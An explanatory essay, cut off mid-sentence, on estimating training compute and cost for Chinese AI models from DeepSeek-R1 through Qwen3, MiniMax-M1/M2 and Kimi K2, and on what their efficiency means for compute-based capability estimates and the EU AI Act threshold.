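# Efficient Chinese AI models since DeepSeek-R1 and what they show about estimating capability from training compute

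## Why did DeepSeek-R1 put compute-based estimates in doubt?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and R1 roughly matched it on the tests that DeepSeek published. R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. DeepSeek disclosed enough about the training for outsiders to work out how much computation it took, and they arrived at about a tenth of the best available guess for o1.

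That was a problem because people who cannot examine an AI model often judge its capability by the computation used to train it. By that reasoning, a model with a tenth of o1's computation should have been clearly weaker than o1. Chinese developers have since released many more models that raise the same problem, including Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Moonshot AI's Kimi series and DeepSeek's own successors up to V4. Whether R1 was an exception or the start of a pattern depends on those models, but R1's own figures need to be examined first, and they are less solid than the headlines of January 2025 suggested.

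### Compute and capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. By mid-2025, the largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP.

These operations adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numerical settings that determine its output. Most of the adjusting happens in pre-training, when the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Post-training then refines the model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning follows,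 in which the model produces its own answers and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The evidence that more training compute produces better models is empirical. Researchers have found that as developers increase parameters, data and compute together, the error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a pattern known as a scaling law. Better prediction has generally gone with better results on exams, mathematics and programming. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give this link as their first reason for regulating by compute. Their other reasons are practical. A developer can estimate the figure before deploying a model or even developing it, and a third party, such as the company that rents out the chips, could in principle check it without seeing anything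 proprietary. They also make an important qualification, that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

The link between training compute and benchmark scores is close enough that Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, has used scores to estimate compute for models whose developers disclosed too little. Its staff fitted a curve between compute and score on each benchmark, using models whose compute they knew. To check the method, they left out each of these models in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable for a quantity that spans several powers of ten. The largest error in the published check was for DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model that came out before R1. The method estimated its compute at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

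### Counting the operations in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek built R1 by applying further post-training to DeepSeek-V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. Nearly all of R1's training compute was therefore used to train V3.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that DeepSeek split most of it into sub-networks ("experts") and only a few of them process each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers each contain 256 experts plus one that every token passes through. In each of these layers, a routing step scores the 256 experts for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process it. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. These active parameters largely determine how much compute training takes.

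The standard rule for that cost is short:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

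C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

At the same total size, a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, would have needed about eighteen times as much training compute, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates each token to the ones before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a fuller count of 250 billion FLOP per token for V3, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the fuller count gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, the paper reports 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times V3's figure and within one per cent of the rule's result. The discrepancy of an eighth for V3 is small compared with the usual error in such estimates, which are often off by a factor of two.

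Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the chips' total running time in seconds by the peak speed of one chip and by the share of that peak the training run achieved, called its utilisation. DeepSeek reported that V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips. A worked example in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses a speed of about 10^15 operations per second for the H100 with 16-bit numbers, and puts the usual utilisation of large runs at 30 to 40 per cent. These values give between 2.9 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, which agrees well with the first estimate.

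The agreement between the two estimates may be too neat, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle faster. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts the H800's 8-bit speed at 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. At 30 to 40 per cent of that speed, the compute estimate rises to between 4.3 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The parameter rule implies that the run achieved only about 23 per cent. That is low because V3's experts sit on many different chips, which have to send each token's data back and forth. The essay estimates that, if all this traffic had gone over the slower of the cluster's two networks, one leg of the journey alone would have taken eleven days of a run that lasted about 55.

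The hardware method is accurate to within a factor of about two when the utilisation is unknown, and the parameter rule is more precise. Outsiders can download V3 and count its parameters, but they can't determine the number of training tokens from the finished model and have to rely on DeepSeek's figure. The reported GPU-hours give that figure some support, because a developer that secretly used five times as many tokens would also have had to understate its GPU-hours by a similar factor.

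### What the $5.6 million bought

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the training cost that became famous, $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. That figure doesn't include R1's own training. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the hours for that training in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
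|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 in total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: trial model R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: the released model | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 in total, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The V3 figures cover only the final training run. DeepSeek's report states that they exclude earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The cost is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented the chips, although it trained on its own cluster, and excludes buying chips and paying staff.

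The $294,000 figure for training R1 became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the paper. CTV News reported it in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. On its own, the figure is badly misleading because it excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out.

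The small R1 figure also matters because a little extra compute produced a large gain in capability. To test reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first showing it worked examples. The training rewarded correct final answers in mathematics, code that passed its tests, and keeping to a set format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training, which took under 4 per cent of the GPU-hours used for V3. A rule that predicts capability from total compute would miss this gain, because the total hardly changed. Erben and colleagues therefore count reasoning models among the reasons the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

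Before DeepSeek published details, Epoch AI guessed that the first phase of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI took its settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which used 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, and this gave about 520 million answers in all. Guo and colleagues later published far smaller settings of 32 questions and 16 answers to each over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Even at 10,000 tokens an answer, that comes to less than one per cent of V3's compute. The hours in the table are a larger share because generating long answers keeps the chips much less busy than pre-training does.

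### January 2025

The stock market reacted little when DeepSeek published V3, with its reported training cost of $5.576 million, in December 2024. The sell-off came a week after R1's release. On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, had fallen more than 15 per cent by midday (*DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies*, Fortune, 2025) and closed nearly 17 per cent down. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value (*Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, Tom's Hardware), the largest one-day loss by any company in US market history (Nusca, Fortune, 2025). The Tom's Hardware article also reports that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 per cent and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost over 10 per cent.

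Investors feared that cheap models would end the dominance of the companies that had spent the most on AI, and of Nvidia as their supplier. The coverage conflated the price of using a model with the cost of training one, and neither figure measures how much computation R1's abilities required. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, but prices depend on the seller's margin, and Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's markup. The $5.6 million was what it would have cost to rent the hardware for one training run.

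Some observers instead concluded that DeepSeek must be hiding something. Epoch AI found this implausible. It said V3's reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of that design, and that the low utilisation made the puzzle "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". V3 did perform much better than older models trained with similar compute. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and scored well below it. But Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's architectural improvements, and Epoch AI attributed the difference to ordinary algorithmic progress.

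R1 was still a surprise, because the compute data suggested that Chinese developers were well behind. Epoch AI had used a snapshot of its database from 7 January 2025, two weeks before R1, to measure how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. It grew by a factor of 2.9 a year in China and 4.8 elsewhere. At that pace, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the scale that others had already reached. Anyone estimating capability from compute would have expected a long wait for a Chinese equivalent of o1, but it took four months.

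### R1 and o1 side by side

The claim that R1 used a tenth of o1's compute for equal capability has two halves, and both need care.

R1 seems roughly equal in capability to the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, with o1 somewhat ahead. Guo and colleagues compared the two using OpenAI's published scores for o1, because they had trouble getting access to it from mainland China. The models were nearly tied in mathematics, with R1 scoring 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024 and o1 scoring 79.2. o1 led by 75.7 to 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a much wider margin, 47.0 to 30.1, on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts. It scored higher on six of the eleven measures with results for both models. Epoch AI called this about as close as anyone could expect, but still thought o1 was the better model overall because developers tend to publish comparisons that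 favour their own models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and, as a "speculative guesstimate", 4 × 10^25 for o1. The R1 figure is sound enough. It adds an allowance for post-training to V3's 3.3 × 10^24, though that allowance now looks too large. The o1 figure is less certain because OpenAI has never said how much compute o1 took. The guess is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the post-training added little.

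OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4o's training compute either. Epoch AI estimated its figure of 3.8 × 10^25 from benchmark scores, using the curves described above. The comparison is supposed to test the link between compute and capability, but one of its two numbers is derived from that link. It still shows that R1 used about a tenth of the compute that a typical model with GPT-4o's scores would have needed, but it is not evidence that OpenAI used ten times as much as DeepSeek. If OpenAI was also more efficient than the curve implies, the true figure for o1 is lower and the gap is smaller.

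### The unexplained factor

Even a solid ratio of ten would not show that DeepSeek had done anything out of the ordinary. R1 came out later than o1, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls all the time as methods improve across the whole field. Some of the saving would have come to any competent developer that waited four months. What needs explaining is the remainder, and dividing out the field's general progress isolates it:

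unexplained factor = (C_ref ÷ C_new) ÷ g^t

C_new is the compute of the new model, and C_ref is that of an earlier reference model of equal capability. The yearly efficiency gain, g, is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year across the field, and t is the number of years between the two releases. A result of 1 means the new model used as much compute as the trend predicts for its capability and release date. A result of 5 means it used one-fifth of that amount, and a result below 1 means it used more.

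For R1, t is a third of a year. If g is 3, a value analysts disagree on, then g^t is the cube root of 3, or about 1.44. Dividing the compute ratio of 10 by 1.44 gives about 6.9, so R1 used about a seventh of the compute expected.

The result is only as reliable as its least reliable input, which here is the guess at o1's compute. If that guess were halved, the result would also halve, to about 3.5. When Epoch AI checked its own method, it found errors of up to a factor of five at the edge of the 90 per cent range. The table shows how an error of that size would change the result.

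| Assumption | Compute ratio | Unexplained factor |
|---|---|---|
| o1 at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, g = 3, four months | 10 | 6.9 |
| o1 at half that | 5 | 3.5 |
| o1 at a fifth of that | 2 | 1.4 |
| o1 at five times that | 50 | 35 |
| g = 6 instead of 3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| One month between releases instead of four | 10 | 9.1 |

The one-month row counts from the December version of o1, which DeepSeek used in its comparison, rather than the September preview. Neither that choice nor the value of g changes the result much, because the interval is so short. If two models were a year apart, doubling g would halve the result.

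Most of the remaining error would make the factor of seven too high. If o1 was somewhat better than R1, then R1 should be compared with a slightly weaker model that used less compute, which lowers the factor. The factor also falls if GPT-4o was more efficient than the models on Epoch AI's curve. In early 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American developers in software efficiency by about six months. That is compatible with a factor of seven only if OpenAI had itself moved well ahead of the curve, in which case the estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1 is too high.

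Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B doesn't require a guess about OpenAI. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI rates its estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as high-precision because it comes from the disclosed parameter and token counts. Five months later, DeepSeek's own tests put V3's base model ahead of it, with only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Five months of general progress at g = 3 account for a factor of 1.58 of the 11.5-fold difference in compute, which again leaves a factor of about 7 unexplained. Llama 3.1 405B was a large dense model, however, so the comparison shows that DeepSeek was far more efficient than Meta in 2024 but doesn't show that it was more efficient than every other developer. A factor between 3 and 7 is a reasonable reading of R1, though the true value could be lower or higher.

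### If the declared compute is all one has

Anyone could download R1 and test how good it was, so no compute-based estimate was needed. Such estimates matter when testing is impossible and the only hard information is a declared amount of compute or a count of chips, such as when a rival company keeps its best model in-house or a government wants to know what a foreign developer will have next year.

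Suppose an analyst in that position had learned in January 2025 only that a Chinese company had trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. With g at 3 and o1 at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the trend implies that no model would match o1 on so little compute until about October 2026, so the analyst would have been wrong by about 21 months. With the lower guess for o1, the error shrinks to about 14 months, which is still a long time in this field.

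The same problem affects the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that providers may estimate the figure from their hardware or from the model's architecture, the two methods applied to V3 above. Both methods put V3 below the threshold. R1 used less than half the threshold amount, yet it roughly matched a model that Epoch AI places above the threshold. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, acknowledge that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

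An imperfect proxy can still be useful if its error is steady. If every efficient Chinese model since R1 had shown an unexplained factor near 7, an outsider could multiply the declared compute by seven and estimate capability much as before. A factor that varies between 1 and 10 from one release to the next is much harder to correct for, because at g = 3 that range amounts to about two years of the whole field's progress.

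## How much compute did Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 use, and how much of it was reported?

Within five months of R1, two more Chinese developers released open-weight reasoning models and published enough detail for outsiders to estimate pre-training compute as they had for V3. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released Qwen3 in April 2025, and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, released MiniMax-M1 in June. Each model took about one and a half times as much pre-training compute as V3, though neither developer published a total. MiniMax published a cost of $534,700, but this covers only the last stage of training, which accounts for about a twentieth of the compute.

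### Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen team describes eight models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Six are dense, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, while the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion in total and 22 billion active. The flagship has 128 experts in each layer, and eight of them process each token.

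All eight models went through pre-training on about 36 trillion tokens, almost two and a half times V3's 14.8 trillion. Alibaba divided it into three stages. It began with over 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages and dialects, then used about 5 trillion tokens with a higher share of science, mathematics, code and reasoning. Finally, it trained the models on some hundreds of billions of tokens of longer documents, which raised the length of text they could handle from 4,096 tokens to 32,768. For the flagship, the parameter rule gives

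C = 6 × (22 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about 1.4 times V3's 3.3 × 10^24, which is easy to miss in the Qwen team's own comparison. The team reports that the flagship's base model beat V3's on 14 of 15 tests with a third of the total parameters and two-thirds of the active ones. Fewer active parameters reduce the compute needed to run the model, but in training the extra tokens more than offset that saving.

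Qwen3-32B, a dense model, took more compute to pre-train than the flagship, using 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP on the same 36 trillion tokens. Yet the flagship's base model scored higher on most of Alibaba's tests, including 71.8 against 61.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order, even though they share a developer, a release date and a training corpus. The Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts models could match its dense ones with a fifth of the active parameters, so a declared FLOP figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model is dense or mixture-of-experts.

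Alibaba post-trained the largest models in four stages. It fine-tuned them on long worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, trained them to answer either with or without visible reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. For the smaller models, Alibaba mostly replaced these stages with distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The small model first learned from text generated by a larger Qwen3 model. It then generated its own answers and learned to match the probabilities the larger model assigned to each token. According to the Qwen team, this produced better small models than reinforcement learning did and took less compute.

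Distillation makes a small model's own training compute a poor guide to the total compute it depended on. Pre-training Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the flagship was its teacher, the small model also depended on an earlier pre-training run that used 37 times as much compute. The eight pre-training runs together took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times as much as the flagship's alone.

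Alibaba published no GPU-hours for pre-training Qwen3's flagship model and no compute figure for its reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't check the 36 trillion pre-training tokens against GPU-hours, as they could with DeepSeek's V3. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, pre-training the flagship would have taken about 3.8 million H800-hours, or $7.7 million at $2 an hour.

Preparing the training data also took compute. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to extract text from PDF files and to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 generated the text, each trillion tokens would have taken 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the flagship's pre-training compute. The total would be small for one or two trillion tokens but not for ten, and the Qwen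 team doesn't say how many trillion it generated.

### What Alibaba disclosed after Qwen3

Alibaba published both the active parameter count and the token count for Qwen3, but it left out at least one of them for most of its later large models.

| Model | Weights | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, April 2025 | Open | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
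| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | Open | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | Closed | Not given | 36 trillion | Roughly 8 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Open | 17 billion | "Trillions" | 1.0 × 10^24 per 10 trillion tokens |
| Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Open, text only | 95 billion | Not given | 5.7 × 10^24 per 10 trillion tokens |

Qwen3-Next was an experiment in making training cheaper. It has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, and Alibaba trained it on a sample of the Qwen3 corpus. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, training used 9.3 per cent as many GPU-hours as Qwen3-32B. The parameter rule puts its training compute at only about 4 per cent of Qwen3-32B's. The difference suggests that each operation took more than twice as much chip time in the sparse model as in the dense one. Sparse models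 therefore save less money than their FLOP counts suggest, and anyone who estimates compute from chip time alone will overestimate it for a very sparse model.

Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, or of its earlier Max models. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* page gives the model's release date as 24 September 2025. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* announcement reports over a trillion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, but no active-parameter count, and nobody outside Alibaba can work it out without the weights. It also reports that chip utilisation was 30 per cent higher than for the previous Max model, but gives neither model's utilisation. If a trillion-parameter model activated the same share of its parameters as Qwen3-235B-A22B, it would have about 94 billion active parameters and would have taken 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With Qwen3-Next's share,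 it would have taken 8.1 × 10^24. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 lies between the two estimates. The higher one seems more likely, since Alibaba says that the architecture follows the Qwen3 series, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to confirm it.

For Qwen3.5, the missing input was the number of training tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement introduced an open-weight model that takes images as well as text and has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Alibaba described its training data only as "trillions of vision-language tokens". The token count also disappeared from Qwen's model cards, the short specifications that accompany downloadable weights. The card for a version of Qwen3-Next lists "Pretraining (15T tokens)" under the training stage, but the same line on the Qwen3.5 card says only that the model went through pre-training and post-training.

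Alibaba then shifted more of its range from open to closed models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max as closed, and the weaker Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as still free to download.

In August 2026 Alibaba partly reversed course. Quartz (2026) reported that it had launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, and would release the weights later. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the weights came out within a week, the first Alibaba had released for a Max model, though the downloadable version handles only text. Qwen's model card lists the number of layers, experts and attention heads but still omits the amount of training data. Alibaba credits part of the improvement to "jointly scaling reinforcement learning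 environments and compute" but quantifies neither.

Even so, Qwen3.8-Max was very likely trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, judging from its active-parameter count. Pre-training would have passed that threshold at about 17.5 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3 and Qwen3-Max. With 36 trillion tokens, it would have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, over four times as much as the Qwen3 flagship.

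*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the same month, gives training compute only as a ratio. It compares Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters in its main network and 6 billion active, with Qwen3.7-Plus, which has 397 billion and 17 billion active. The newer base model used about a third of the active parameters and a third of the tokens, so about a ninth of the training FLOP. It scored higher on eight of Alibaba's fourteen tests and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others.

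That is a large saving between one generation and the next, if the tests measure what matters. The Qwen team must have known both token counts to calculate the ratio, but it published neither. If Qwen3.7-Plus used 36 trillion tokens, Flash-Next took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If Qwen3.7-Plus used twice as many, that estimate doubles. The report shows that Alibaba became more efficient by its own measure, but outsiders still have to guess where either model belongs on a chart of compute against capability.

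### MiniMax-M1 and its base model

MiniMax built M1 on MiniMax-Text-01, a general mixture-of-experts model from January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active. The token counts for that model appear in *MiniMax-01* (2025), mostly in a passage about how fast the training software adjusted the parameters. MiniMax trained for 7.2 trillion tokens at one learning rate, 3.2 trillion at a lower one and a further trillion while reducing the rate step by step. It then used 358 billion tokens to extend the model to longer texts. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company continued pre-training with another 7.5 trillion tokens before starting on reasoning, and raised the share of science, code, books and reasoning material to 70 per cent. That makes about 19.3 trillion tokens, so

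C = 6 × (45.9 × 10^9) × (19.3 × 10^12) ≈ 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

M1 therefore took more pre-training compute than either V3 or the Qwen3 flagship. MiniMax claimed to be efficient in other parts of the process, starting with attention, which relates each token to the ones before it.

For this step, the model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. In ordinary attention, it compares each token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the results determine how much weight each earlier value gets. With n tokens and lists of length d, the work grows as n² × d, so a text twice as long needs four times the arithmetic. Linear attention leaves out a step called the softmax, which rescales each token's comparisons so that they add up to one. Without it, the multiplications can happen in a different order:

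(Q × Kᵀ) × V = Q × (Kᵀ × V)

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and the ᵀ means K's rows and columns are swapped. The left-hand order produces an intermediate table with n × n entries, while the right-hand order needs only d × d entries and its number of operations grows as n × d². MiniMax used d = 128, so at 100,000 tokens the right-hand order needs about 780 times fewer operations for this part of the calculation.

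Because a token may draw only on earlier tokens, the model has to update the small table one token at a time, which is slow on chips built to do thousands of things at once. Lightning attention, the version MiniMax used, cuts the text into blocks. Within each block it keeps the ordinary order of operations, and between blocks it uses the order that needs less compute.

The small table stays the same size however long the text is, so it can't preserve every earlier token exactly. To make up for this, MiniMax kept ordinary attention in one in eight layers. MiniMax's theoretical calculations show M1 needing less than half of R1's FLOP to write a 64,000-token answer, and about a quarter at 100,000 tokens.

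These savings apply to long answers, which matter in reinforcement learning and everyday use. They reduced pre-training compute much less, because MiniMax trained the base model mainly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and at that length most of the computation happens outside attention. M1 also activates about a quarter more parameters per token than R1.

### CISPO

MiniMax's other claim concerned the reinforcement learning itself. Generating answers is expensive, so developers usually adjust the model several times using the same batch. In MiniMax's setup there were 16 rounds per batch. After the first round, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, and the software corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

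r = probability of the token under the current model ÷ its probability under the model that wrote it

In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, the software ignores a token once an update has moved its r too far in the direction the reward favours. This stops a single batch from changing the model too much, but MiniMax found that it also discarded some of the most useful tokens. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning, are rare, and the base model gave them low probabilities. One update could raise r sharply for such a word, and the software then ignored it in the remaining rounds.

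CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation) keeps every token and limits the size of the correction by multiplying each token's contribution by r or a fixed ceiling, whichever is smaller. A word like "Wait" therefore still influences training in all 16 rounds.

MiniMax tested CISPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model, using mathematics problems. CISPO matched the AIME 2024 accuracy of DAPO, a recent refinement of GRPO, in half as many training steps, which is the basis for the reported doubling of speed. Unlike most such claims, this one rests on a controlled comparison, but it covers only one dense model and one mathematics test. M1 is a far larger mixture-of-experts model that MiniMax also trained on software engineering and writing.

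### What the $534,700 paid for

MiniMax says the figure is the rental cost of M1's full reinforcement-learning run, which used 512 H800 chips for three weeks. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours (512 × 21 × 24), at $2.07 an hour. If MiniMax assumed the same $2 an hour as DeepSeek, the run lasted just under 22 days.

Converting the hours to FLOP requires an assumption about utilisation. At 30 per cent of each chip's theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second, the low end of the usual range for pre-training, the run would have used 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Reinforcement learning probably achieves lower utilisation, and at 10 per cent the figure would be 0.9 × 10^23. Even at peak for the whole three weeks, the total would have been 9.3 × 10^23, less than a fifth of the compute used for pre-training.

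The table uses 30 per cent for every stage and $2 an hour for pre-training. Only the hours and cost in the last row come from MiniMax.

| Stage | Amount of training | FLOP | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01: pre-training | 11.4 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Text-01: extension to longer texts | 0.36 trillion tokens | 0.1 × 10^24 | 0.09 million | $0.2 million |
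| M1: further pre-training | 7.5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.9 million | $3.8 million |
| M1: reinforcement learning | 512 chips for three weeks | 0.3 × 10^24 | 0.26 million | $0.53 million |

On these assumptions, M1 cost about $10 million to train, roughly nineteen times the headline figure. If pre-training ran at 40 per cent utilisation, the total falls to about $8 million, or fifteen times that figure. Both totals include Text-01, which MiniMax had already paid for and might have built anyway. But the further pre-training was specifically for M1, and it alone would have cost five to seven times as much as the reinforcement learning. Like DeepSeek's figures, these totals leave out experiments and failed runs, whose cost Epoch AI has tried to estimate from MiniMax's disclosed spending.

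The figure is easy to compare with R1's $294,000 because both developers used H800s. M1's reinforcement learning took 258,000 GPU-hours, even with the savings from lightning attention and CISPO, while all of R1's training on top of V3, including its trial model, took 147,000. MiniMax probably used the savings to do more training, since it let the model write answers of up to 80,000 tokens and trained it on a wide range of tasks.

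CISPO's savings hardly affect an estimate of M1's total compute. If MiniMax had needed twice as many steps without CISPO, the total would have risen from about 5.6 to 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so an analyst unaware of the method would have been off by about 5 per cent.

### MiniMax-M2 and its successors

MiniMax was more open about pre-training for its next generation than Alibaba was in the same period. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), published in May 2026, covers the models from M2 to M2.7. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active. MiniMax trained it on 19.9 trillion tokens at first and another 9.3 trillion while it lowered the learning rate and extended the model to longer texts. That gives

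C = 6 × (9.8 × 10^9) × (29.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a third of M1's pre-training compute and half of V3's. MiniMax used one and a half times as many tokens as for M1, but cut the active parameters by almost four-fifths.

MiniMax also gave up lightning attention, and M2 uses ordinary attention in every layer. During the development of Text-01, models with the hybrid design had seemed to match ordinary attention on standard benchmarks. At larger scale, MiniMax found that they were clearly worse at problems that require several linked steps of reasoning. For M2, it also tried to reduce compute by limiting some layers to a window of recent tokens. The results on short tests were almost identical, with 85.6 against 85.5 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but on one retrieval test with texts of 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 90 to 72.

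This is a warning about efficiency claims, because a method that saves compute with no apparent drawback may have one that the chosen tests don't measure. It doesn't show that linear attention fails, since Alibaba has used a different version of it in three-quarters of the layers of its models since Qwen3-Next. In a trial with a 25-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found that this mixture beat ordinary attention on eight of nine tests.

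The figure of 1.7 × 10^24 excludes post-training on tasks such as programming, web research and office work, to which MiniMax attributes most of M2's practical ability. It also excludes the compute used to train what MiniMax calls "a rotating set of strong teacher models", which supplied some of the post-training examples. MiniMax describes a single pre-training programme for the series and a post-training process that changed from version to version. The parameter rule therefore gives the same figure for M2 and M2.7, although MiniMax reports that M2.7 is clearly better at long, multi-step tasks.

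## How much compute did the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use?

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. K2 took slightly less pre-training compute than DeepSeek-V3, and K2.5, released in January 2026, took about twice as much as K2. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a far larger model. Moonshot doesn't seem to have published how many tokens it trained K3 on, but with a plausible token count, K3's compute would be three to ten times K2's.

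### Kimi K2

K2 closely follows V3's design. It has the same 61 layers and sends each token to eight experts, but each layer has 384 experts to choose from instead of 256. That raises the total from 671 billion parameters to 1.04 trillion, while the active parameters fall from 37 to 32.6 billion. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

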